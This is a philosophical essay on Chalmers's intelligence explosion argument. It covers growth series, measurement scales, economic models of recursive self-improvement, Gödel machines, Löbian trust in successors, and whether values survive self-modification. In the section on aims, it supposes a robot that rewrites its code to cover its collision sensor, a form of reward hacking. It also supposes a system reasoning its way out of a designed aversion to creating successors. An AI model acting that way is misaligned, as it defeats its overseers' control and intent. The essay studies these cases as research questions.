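A machine slightly more intelligent than any human would still be far from superintelligence. According to the amplification premise, a line of successors will reach it. Chalmers defends this premise by mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. If the first falls, and each one that falls knocks over the next, they all fall.

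AI₀ creates the first AI+ system, AI₁, and δ is again the gap in intelligence between them. The proportionality thesis justifies each step from one system to the next, and the rest of the argument consists of definitions and arithmetic. The thesis implies that AI₁ can build a system at least δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could build. Since AI₀ built AI₁, AI₁ can build an AI₂ at least δ more intelligent than itself, and so on.

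Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, one value of δ and a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times, so that a finite number of steps is enough to reach superintelligence.

### Three series that start with the same gain

Suppose human intelligence is 1, superintelligence is 100, and the first AI+ system scores 1.1, a 10% gain. The outcome depends on how much of that gain each later generation can repeat.

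If every generation gains another 10%, as the proportionality thesis predicts, generation n scores 1.1ⁿ, which first exceeds 100 when n is 49.

Chalmers himself illustrates diminishing returns with gains that halve each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, and the series never ends, but from a starting score of 1 the scores run 1.1, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and never pass about 1.21.

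In the third series, generation n gains 10% divided by n, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The first two match those in the halving series, but here intelligence grows without limit. Reaching 100 times the starting level, however, takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or roughly two trillion years at one generation a second.

| Gain in each generation | Score after 10 generations | Score after 49 | Hundredfold |
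|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 107 | Generation 49 |
| Half the previous gain | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.55 | About generation 6 × 10¹⁹ |

Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines is true in all three cases, so it cannot by itself establish an explosion. A critic therefore does not have to find an upper limit on intelligence; showing that the gains shrink too quickly would be enough.

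The number of generations also doesn't determine how long each one takes. To conclude "soon after" rather than just "eventually", Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains.

### Whether there is a quantity to measure

These calculations treat intelligence as a number whose ratios are meaningful. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Suppose that four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. A scale that counts doublings would keep them in the same order but score them 1, 2, 3 and 4. On the first scale, each new machine scores 100% higher than the one before. On the second, the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%, so returns appear to diminish.

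He responds by limiting the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well. We can rank people and animals fairly well by intuition, but we can hardly judge whether a great physicist is twice as intelligent as an average one or only 1.1 times. IQ scores don't help either, because they only place a person relative to other people, so a score of 150 does not make someone 50 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

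Part of Pigliucci's complaint about undefined terms therefore still holds. Chalmers's comparison with mice gives an example of a large gap in intelligence but no unit for measuring it, so nobody can say whether the gap amounts to 49 steps of 10% or to 500.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different worry in the 2012 symposium. He thinks any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would matter a great deal. He adds that the argument might work equally well on a less human-centred measure. This seems to answer Dennett, though a measure can matter to people and still lack meaningful ratios.

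In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a less human-centred measure. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalize. If two programs learn a card game equally well, one from ten games and the other from ten million, the first is more intelligent. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions this definition as one way to quantify what the argument is about. One advantage is that experience can be counted, as with the number of games played. But a system that learns quickly may not be good at designing other systems that learn quickly, so the proportionality thesis would still need separate support.

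### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that no single property deserves the name "intelligence", so he restates the argument using two capacities for the two roles that intelligence had in the original. G is a self-amplifying capacity, such as the ability to write programs, including programs that write programs. H is a capacity that we care about for its own sake and that rises with G, such as the ability to solve scientific problems.

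His formal version uses these definitions:

- A **parameter** assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures a capacity if a higher number always goes with more of that capacity.
- **G′** is a system's ability to create systems with G. Its value is the highest G that the system can give to anything it creates.
- G **strictly tracks** another parameter if, whenever one system has more G than another, it leads by at least as large a ratio on the other parameter.
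- G **loosely tracks** H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds it.
- G is **self-amplifying** relative to us if we can create systems with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever more capable systems that follows.

Suppose the best human programmers score 100 at programming (their G) and can create a program that scores 110 (their G′). The new program has 1.1 times their G, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.1 times their G′ and can create a program that scores at least 121. That program can create one that scores at least 133.1, and repeating this step makes G explode.

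H can rise much more slowly. If a hundredfold increase in scientific ability required a thousandfold increase in programming ability, it would take 73 generations of 10% gains instead of 49. The systems in the line also don't all need to have H themselves. Skill in design is unlikely to make a system happy, but a skilled designer might be able to create happy systems, so happiness could explode in a side branch if the designers chose to create it.

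The restatement answers objections to the word "intelligence". It also shows that an explosion in one ability guarantees no improvement in any other, and Chalmers considers it an open question how far abilities rise together. Some abilities have a natural ceiling. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, after which no increase in G will help. Forecasting next month's weather may be similar, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they ruin any forecast. If politics or war is similarly unpredictable, a machine could be vastly better than people at programming but only somewhat better at predicting what an enemy will do.

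The problem of scale remains because strict tracking compares ratios. Suppose that the systems follow the halving series and never pass its limit of 1.21. One could relabel their scores of 1.1, 1.155 and 1.184 as 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331, and keep multiplying by 1.1. The new numbers preserve the order, so by the definition above they still measure the same capacity, and they grow without limit although the machines hardly improve. But no H would grow along with them. So a defender has to show that H grows, measured in units that mean something outside the argument, such as diseases cured or theorems proved.

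### Reasons to expect lasting gains

McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked the definition of AIₙ₊₁, which requires it to exceed AIₙ by at least δ and so rules out such a series. The reply is correct but settles little, because defining AIₙ₊₁ this way doesn't ensure that anyone will be able to build one. Chalmers accepts that the claim that one can be built is open to question, and denies only that the mathematics of shrinking series is a reason to reject it.

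McDermott also argued that no method of improving programs can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, and that a slightly extendible one is enough. After that, he says, systems would devise new methods as they became more intelligent.

One version of McDermott's objection appeals to computational complexity. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, most computer scientists believe that any program guaranteed to find the best answer will take impractically long on some large problems. McDermott inferred that no method can keep producing programs that solve ever larger problems of this kind quickly. But superintelligence does not require perfect answers in every case. Delivery firms plan good routes every day, and a machine could plan much better routes than people do without finding the best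 ones.

Chalmers gives a short positive case for the proportionality thesis. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He also expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that produce gains of more than 10% in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whose design abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, but who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

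Chalmers also considers the worry that improvement might get stuck. A designer who makes only small improvements could reach a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. He replies that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some small change will usually still improve it, and that designers can jump directly to a very different kind of design they have identified as promising.

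Chalmers reports that a teacher in one of his audiences, at Berkeley, suggested a parallel that helps test how much of the intelligence explosion argument is specific to machines. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers wonders whether to call this an analogue or a parody. He points out that we may not know how to produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Pupils' brains also limit how much they can improve.

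A defender can reply that machines are different because an AI designer can give its successor more memory or a different architecture, whereas a teacher has to work with the brains students already have. That is a good reason to expect more from machine design than from teaching, but it doesn't show that the gains will stay proportionate. Good's original wording also fits the superteacher just as well as the ultraintelligent machine.

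Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it covers only one moment, the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been used up. Sceptics can grant that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Second, the example relies on conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but less able to design a computer. It is also not obvious that his design ability was only slightly above average, or that the machines he designed had any design ability at all.

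The last point is particularly damaging because the thesis is about designers that produce better designers, and early computers did not design computers. Turing's work is evidence that a talented person can make something important, but it does not show this cycle happening even once.

### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, so later ones take longer to catch. Pharmaceutical companies obtained more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, only by adding people and money, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that better researchers would not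 escape this pattern, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them.

Even a small decline in the gain from each generation matters if it compounds. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 1% smaller than the one before (9.9%, then 9.8%), intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level at generation 65, slightly later than the 49 generations it would take with constant 10% gains. If each gain is instead 5% smaller than the last, intelligence never exceeds about seven times its starting level. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which case would apply to machines that do not yet exist.

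Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gives a faster model of growth. In this model, the rate at which a system's intelligence increases is the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. On Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To support falling recalcitrance, he supposes that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, as in Moore's law. But chip makers' effort was not constant, so the history of Moore's law is evidence of rising recalcitrance.

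This is a serious objection to Bostrom, but Chalmers's argument does not require hyperbolic growth. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he treats as too slow for what many people mean by an explosion. That rate would still be fast enough for Chalmers's argument, which requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+.

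Thorstad's last argument is that performance has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power went with only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The games are weaker examples than they look, because chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where each 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

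Thorstad invites opponents to offer other measures that show exponential growth. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Thomas Kwa and his colleagues at METR reported in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Someone who counts doublings instead of task length can still describe the same record as linear.

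*Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, replies to recent sceptics. It distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis of rapid progress from a strong one, and claims that the weak version is better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. It also gives a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. Defending only the weak version is sensible if the aim is to justify precautions, but it gives less support to Chalmers, whose conclusion requires AI++.

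An online discussion of the draft focused on how much research additional AI researchers would do. The model assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to computing power, so ten times the computing power is equivalent to ten times as many researchers. A critic replied that a company staffed by copies of one talented engineer would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between people with different backgrounds. One author answered that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less able people. Both effects seem real. If duplication made useful research rise only with the square root of computing power, ten times the computing power would yield about three times the research.

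### Speed as a substitute

Chalmers thinks that even if intelligence stops rising, faster and more numerous minds might produce something close to a singularity. He imagines a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. Such a being, he says, would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

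Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who thinks a singularity is likely, argued that it is hard to distinguish an increase in speed from an increase in intelligence. Chalmers agrees, citing the instant Manhattan Project as an example. He suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which changes count as increases in intelligence. Hutter also asked whether anyone inside an explosion would notice it. People might not notice if everything sped up equally, but Chalmers expects that some processes would not speed up and that people could use them for comparison.

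Speed could make up for a lot of missing intelligence in mathematics or programming, where most of the work is thinking. In other fields, the processes that don't speed up become bottlenecks. If a project has ten stages of equal length and a machine completes nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of the original time. The Manhattan Project had to build factories to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, so a very fast mind would have finished the design sooner but still had to wait for the material.

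Relying on speed also conflicts with Chalmers's assumption, in his 2010 paper, that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. By that standard, a fast population of AI+ systems could transform the world without being AI++, and the amplification premise would still be false.

### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

Chalmers allows that a system much less intelligent than a human could start an intelligence explosion, provided it could improve itself or design a better successor. AI systems now write code and propose experiments for the people who develop the next ones, so economists have begun to ask how strong this feedback is.

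*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure means little without knowing that it refers to the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

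Their model has two feedback loops. Past discoveries affect how easy the next ones are, and greater efficiency produces more capable AI systems, which then help with research. They describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in a result when its cause increases by 1%. With other inputs such as human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in efficiency accelerates if

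(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1.

If the first term is 0.4 and AI gives no help, doubling efficiency multiplies the amount researchers add to it each year by only 1.3, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a third. If AI's help adds 0.8, for a total of 1.2, the same doubling multiplies the yearly addition by 2.3, and the percentage growth rate rises. Ideas get harder to find in the same way in both cases. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and microchips therefore bears on the first term, which studies of traditional industries put well below 1, but it cannot by itself show that the sum is below 1.

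The formula also avoids part of the problem of scale. Capabilities appear in it twice, as an effect of efficiency and as a cause of research. Rescaling the capability scores, say by taking logarithms, therefore raises one elasticity by the same factor as it lowers the other, and their product stays the same. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether efficiency accelerates, but it still affects whether capabilities do. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could speed up while capabilities reached a ceiling.

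They then make a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to compare models. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI tools help engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every eight points, rather than every five as it would at 15%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

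This is the most direct evidence available on whether better AI leads to better AI, and it is evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. It is weaker evidence about the proportionality thesis, because the 9% describes AI systems that assist human researchers, while the thesis concerns systems more intelligent than any human that design their own successors. The figure also measures only one point on the curve, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies equally to using the figure to dismiss a later explosion.

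If the total elasticity were below 1, growth would keep slowing but would not hit a ceiling. For example, if efficiency grows at 10% a year at first and the total elasticity is 0.5, efficiency reaches 100 times its starting level after 180 years, compared with just under 50 years at a steady 10%. If intelligence behaved in the same way, its growth would be too slow for Chalmers's "soon after", but humans would still end up far behind.

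Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition in a different way. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. More money or researchers can speed up progress without changing the ratio. So rapid progress on benchmarks does not show that AI is amplifying itself, and a system that has just crossed the threshold might look much like one that has not.

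The ratio can also fall back below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current approach to AI, and research gets harder in proportion to 2 divided by the distance left to that limit. If the feedback had a constant strength of 4, the ratio would start at 2, drop to 1 at the halfway point and keep falling. Gains would compound for a while and then fade, unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit. The delay before an improvement reaches the next system also limits how fast gains can compound. With a ratio of 2, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double in each development cycle, however much research the company does during that cycle.

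Laboratories also learn from one another, so measurements within one company could miss the effect. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal ratio of 0.6 and gain as much from each other's improvements as from their own. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but their combined ratio is 1.2.

Chalmers's question about G and H takes a practical form in the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI training, and the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems might become extremely good at the narrow ones while medicine and engineering improved at their usual pace. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of capability over several generations of systems. Some of the data would have to come from AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing,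 how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

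## Whether a mind can rewrite itself

The common picture of the intelligence explosion as a machine rewriting its own mind conflates three activities. A system can design a successor without changing itself. It can retrain itself, letting a learning algorithm adjust its internal connections in response to new examples, much as practice changes a pianist's brain without her knowing which synapses have changed. Or it can edit its own code, replacing the instructions that produce its thinking.

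Good's argument requires only that machines design successors, so each machine could leave its own program unchanged. Self-editing matters more to people who hope to upload themselves and then catch up with the machines, since they want to become more intelligent themselves rather than be replaced by a more intelligent successor.

A mind that consists of code may not be able to read that code. Chalmers imagines AI systems living in a virtual world, where one process simulates the world's physics and a separate process runs their thinking. If they opened their simulated heads, they would find no brains inside. To improve themselves, they would need a special way to monitor and reprogram their own thoughts, unlike human perception or introspection. An uploaded person would be in the same position unless whoever ran the computer gave her access.

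### The model and the program around it

The claim that an AI agent built on a language model has rewritten itself is ambiguous, because it could refer to the model or to the program around it. The model is a very large collection of numbers set by training. The program is ordinary software, written by engineers, that passes text to the model, carries out the commands it produces and stores its notes. An agent that is good at programming can edit this program, perhaps adding a faster way to search files or a step that tests each answer before submitting it. The agent may then solve more problems, although the model has not changed.

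Changing the model itself normally means retraining it. Nobody can read most of its weights as instructions, so an agent cannot go through them line by line as it would a program.

Experimenters can separate the two kinds of improvement by running the old and new programs with the same model. Suppose an agent solves 30% of a set of problems, then 45% after one rewrite of the surrounding program, 50% after a second and 51% after a third. The gains are real, but their shrinking size suggests that the program is approaching the limit of what this model can do. They resemble the gains a person makes by reorganizing her office. To show that a system had improved its own model, experimenters would have to compare the old and new models using the same program.

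### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, provided that it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its designers also give it a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things are going. In the standard version, this is the total reward the machine can expect to receive from now until the end of its life. The machine then works as follows:

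1. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs of actions, and the machine's initial program, including the proof searcher. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
2. The proof searcher tries out many small programs, each of which may propose a rewrite and construct a proof about it. It works in phases and gives more time to programs that it rates as more probable at the outset. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10.
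3. These small programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed operations, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
4. The searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
5. When it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time to switch and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

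The comparison in step 4 keeps the machine from automatically adopting the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 seconds left and earns one unit of reward per second. One rewrite would double this rate but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000. If the machine instead keeps searching, it will find a rewrite after 100 seconds that triples the original rate, for a total of 100 + 2,700 = 2,800. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false. A rewrite that doubled the rate without disturbing the search would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, so the machine might be able to prove that it should switch to that one.

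Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that it is better than waiting for an alternative. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since it also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes. Consistent axioms can also be false. A robot whose axioms exaggerate the width of a doorway may prove that it should move faster and then hit the frame.

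Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. He replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, as when programmers keep a new version of a program because it did better in tests. A Gödel machine can also learn from tests, but only if its axioms let it prove that, given the results, switching to the new version has the higher expected utility.

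Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best action is to press a lever repeatedly, and a starting program that spends a long time on preparations that bring no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the preparations and start pressing. This shows that a Gödel machine could improve itself in a simple world, but it gives little idea of how long the proof search would take for a large program in an unfamiliar world.

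In 2010, Chalmers mentioned Gödel machines as a theoretical example of self-improvement below the human level, but noted that nobody had implemented them and that the practical obstacles were large. In the 2012 symposium, Schmidhuber urged philosophers to stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was nearly there. Chalmers answered that he lacked the expertise to assess this fully, but that it gave him pause that the implementation "lags so far behind the theory". He asked for evidence that a version capable of starting an intelligence explosion could be built within the next century. The optimality theorem cannot provide that evidence, because it sets no limit on how long it takes to find a useful proof.

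### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem that mathematical logic creates for a machine that acts only after proving that the action is safe. The problem remains even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that agent A writes its proofs in a formal system T and is considering whether to build B, a more capable agent that follows the same rule and also uses T.

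A cannot approve B by checking its future actions one at a time. If A could predict everything B would do, B would have nothing to add except speed. A has to rely on general facts about how B makes decisions. MIRI's *New report* (2015), with which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection". The trouble arises when A tries it:

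1. A knows that B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve B, A must prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
3. A therefore needs T to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S itself.
5. So T proves that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

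A system that proves its own proofs reliable in this way is useless as a test of safety. The result is closely related to Gödel's discovery that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. If S is an absurdity such as "0 = 1", then "if T proves S, then S" amounts to the claim that T is consistent.

A could avoid the problem by giving B a weaker system whose proofs T can show to be reliable. But B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system. If A starts with a system that has five such levels beneath it, the sixth generation after A has no system left to use. Starting with more levels only postpones this, and the most capable machines still have the weakest proof systems.

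Schmidhuber points out that a proof of the target theorem takes account of all the later rewrites that the present one affects. That is true of any proof the machine finds, but it does not show that the machine can find one when the benefit depends on its future proofs being reliable. He thinks it would be easy to justify, for example, a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Yet a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, so even here the machine seems to need some assurance that its later proofs are reliable.

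The difficulty affects the design of successors as much as self-editing, but it threatens Good's argument only if the machines refuse to act without proof. An AI that tested its successor thoroughly and accepted a small risk could go ahead, as human engineers do. The difficulty more directly undermines the hope of guaranteeing a good outcome. Yudkowsky and others have advocated AI systems that people can prove will always have benign values and will create only systems with the same property. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect the first AI+ to come about this way, though he regarded it as an ideal worth aiming for.

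Reasoning with probabilities offers a possible way out. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents who reason this way would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results on when an agent will trust its later self. They count one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

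Some agents have a clear reason not to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that would refuse after seeing heads has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. Demski and his co-authors study updateless decision theory, on which an agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent would pay after seeing heads anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

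Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation. If its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose the same behaviour without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could plan its whole life at once, and one that did would make no later decisions, so the question of whether to trust them would not arise.

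An agent that chooses its responses one at a time is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent will not prefer to modify itself if it faces no problems of this kind. They concede that this comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good, which is what they had hoped to explain.

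### Brittle software and self-knowledge

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objects to the whole idea on more practical grounds. He argues that large software is brittle and does not improve as hardware does. A faster chip runs an old program faster but does not fix its mistakes. One wrong character can stop a program from working, and a change that fixes one part may break another that relied on the old behaviour.

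The objection is strongest against a system that edits its own code many times. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious unnoticed fault, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites without one is about 37%. If better tests catch nine in ten of those faults, the chance rises to about 90%. An AI could also edit a copy of itself, compare it with the original and discard it if it did worse. But a fault in the part that does the comparing could survive every comparison, and a machine that checks its own judgement is more exposed to this than a team of engineers with independent tools.

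Proofs could catch some errors that tests miss. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that programs able to inspect and modify themselves be required to attach a proof to each modification. Such programs have been hard to reason about because a change made while the program is running can alter the meaning of the rest of its code. A payroll program, for example, might have to include a proof that a rewrite will never pay anyone twice. This requirement is much weaker than a Gödel machine's, since the proof need only show that the modification preserves chosen properties, and the modification could still make the program worse in every other way.

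Lanier's objection has less force against retraining. A small change to one of a neural network's many connections usually changes its behavior only slightly, whereas a small change to a line of code may change a program's behavior enormously. Retraining can still damage existing abilities, but it does not depend on finding exactly the right instruction.

Aleksander's demand for complete self-knowledge also applies to some routes to machine intelligence more than others. Chalmers replies that emulation needs little theory, but this answers the demand only up to the human level, because emulation alone goes no further. His other examples, artificial evolution and machine learning, are a stronger reply. They may reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one, so their users need not understand human intelligence first.

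Someone with an emulation could try to improve it through artificial evolution, by making a thousand copies, altering each one slightly and keeping whichever solved problems best. They would not need to know why an alteration helped, but this would be a disturbing way to treat the copies if they were conscious.

Aleksander's demand is more plausible for deliberate self-editing, where the editor has to predict what a change will do. Even then, a system can have a complete description of itself without understanding it. A Gödel machine starts with its entire program among its axioms, but it may still be unable to work out whether a particular change would help.

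### Whether its aims would survive

A system that could reliably rewrite itself might also change what it wants. Chalmers uses "values" broadly, for an AI's goals, desires and preferences, and contrasts two views of how they relate to reason. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a being could want almost anything, however intelligent it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others.

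On the Humean view, a self-rewriting mind has good reason to keep its basic aims. It judges a proposed rewrite by the values it has now, and a future self with different values would usually do worse by that standard. A machine devoted to scientific progress would reject a rewrite that made it care only about chess, because it could foresee that less science would get done. The Gödel machine is Humean by design. Its target theorem compares possible futures using its current utility function, so it would replace that function only if it expected the change to produce more utility as measured by the current function.

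A system that rewrites itself can preserve its utility function without preserving what its designers intended. Suppose a robot loses reward whenever a sensor registers a collision. If the robot rewrote its code so that it would cover the sensor, it could increase its expected reward without changing its utility function.

Chalmers describes other ways values could go astray even if every system tries to pass on its own. In a crisis, a machine might have to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Creating or enhancing a system might also have unforeseen consequences. The values that last may also be the wrong ones. Chalmers warns that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

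On the Kantian view, a mind might abandon its original aims because it had become intelligent enough to see that they were irrational. Designers would then have less control over later systems, but those systems might have better values than their designers. Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, we could expect an intelligence explosion to bring "a morality explosion along with it".

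That conclusion needs several further steps, and Chalmers questions them. A system might be intelligent, even brilliant at designing chips, without being rational in Kant's sense. Kant may also have built morality into his idea of rationality. And reason could constrain values without making them moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

A change in a machine's aims would not settle the dispute, because a Humean can attribute it to error or to poorly chosen goals. A better test would be to start several systems with different aims, increase their intelligence and see whether their aims converged. Convergence would be some evidence for Kant, provided the systems had not learned the same values from the same training material.

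The Humean prediction also assumes that a system has aims it can identify and protect. Chalmers notes that designers can build systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, but says it is not obvious that all AIs, or people, work this way. A trained network may have no component that encodes its aims. Retraining could then change those aims without the network ever considering the change.

This matters for one of Chalmers's suggestions for slowing an explosion down, which is to give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people can study them before deciding whether to continue. The aversion would also have to cover self-editing and retraining, because otherwise a system could make itself far more intelligent without creating a successor. A Kantian would add that the system might reason its way out of the aversion.

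Chalmers expects emulated people to begin with much the same basic values as the people they came from, though new circumstances might change their less basic values. They might come to care more about other emulations, for example. But people, unlike Gödel machines, often have desires they would prefer not to have. An uploaded smoker with access to her own code might delete her craving for cigarettes. She might then delete her anxiety and, no longer anxious, see little reason to keep her caution. She would approve of each edit when she made it, even if she would have refused the whole series at the start.

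## Whether intelligence and agency depend on a living body and a culture

A smoker's craving depends on her lungs and bloodstream as well as her brain, so it isn't clear how much of it would be left for her to delete after uploading. Similarly, some critics regard thinking in general as something an organism does in its surroundings, and they doubt that an emulated brain or a program could do it alone.

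### A brain in a vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain that floats in a tank of nutrients while a computer feeds signals to its nerves. Heylighen borrowed the image for his contribution to the 2012 symposium, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is rooted in a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world through the senses and movement.
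2. The self-improving AI that Chalmers describes is a closed system without that exchange.
3. So superhuman intelligence could not arise in it.

Catching a ball illustrates the first premise. A fielder starts running, watches how the ball seems to move and keeps correcting her course, rather than first calculating where it will land. Using her legs and eyes this way replaces some of the calculation she would otherwise need.

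The word "rooted" could mean that a person needs a body to acquire intelligence, or that they need one to exercise it at all. In 1995 a stroke left the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed. He composed a book by blinking his left eye while an assistant recited the alphabet. Bauby could still think with hardly any movement, but he had already lived in an ordinary body for more than forty years. An upload would similarly start with a brain that a body had already shaped, while a newly built AI would not.

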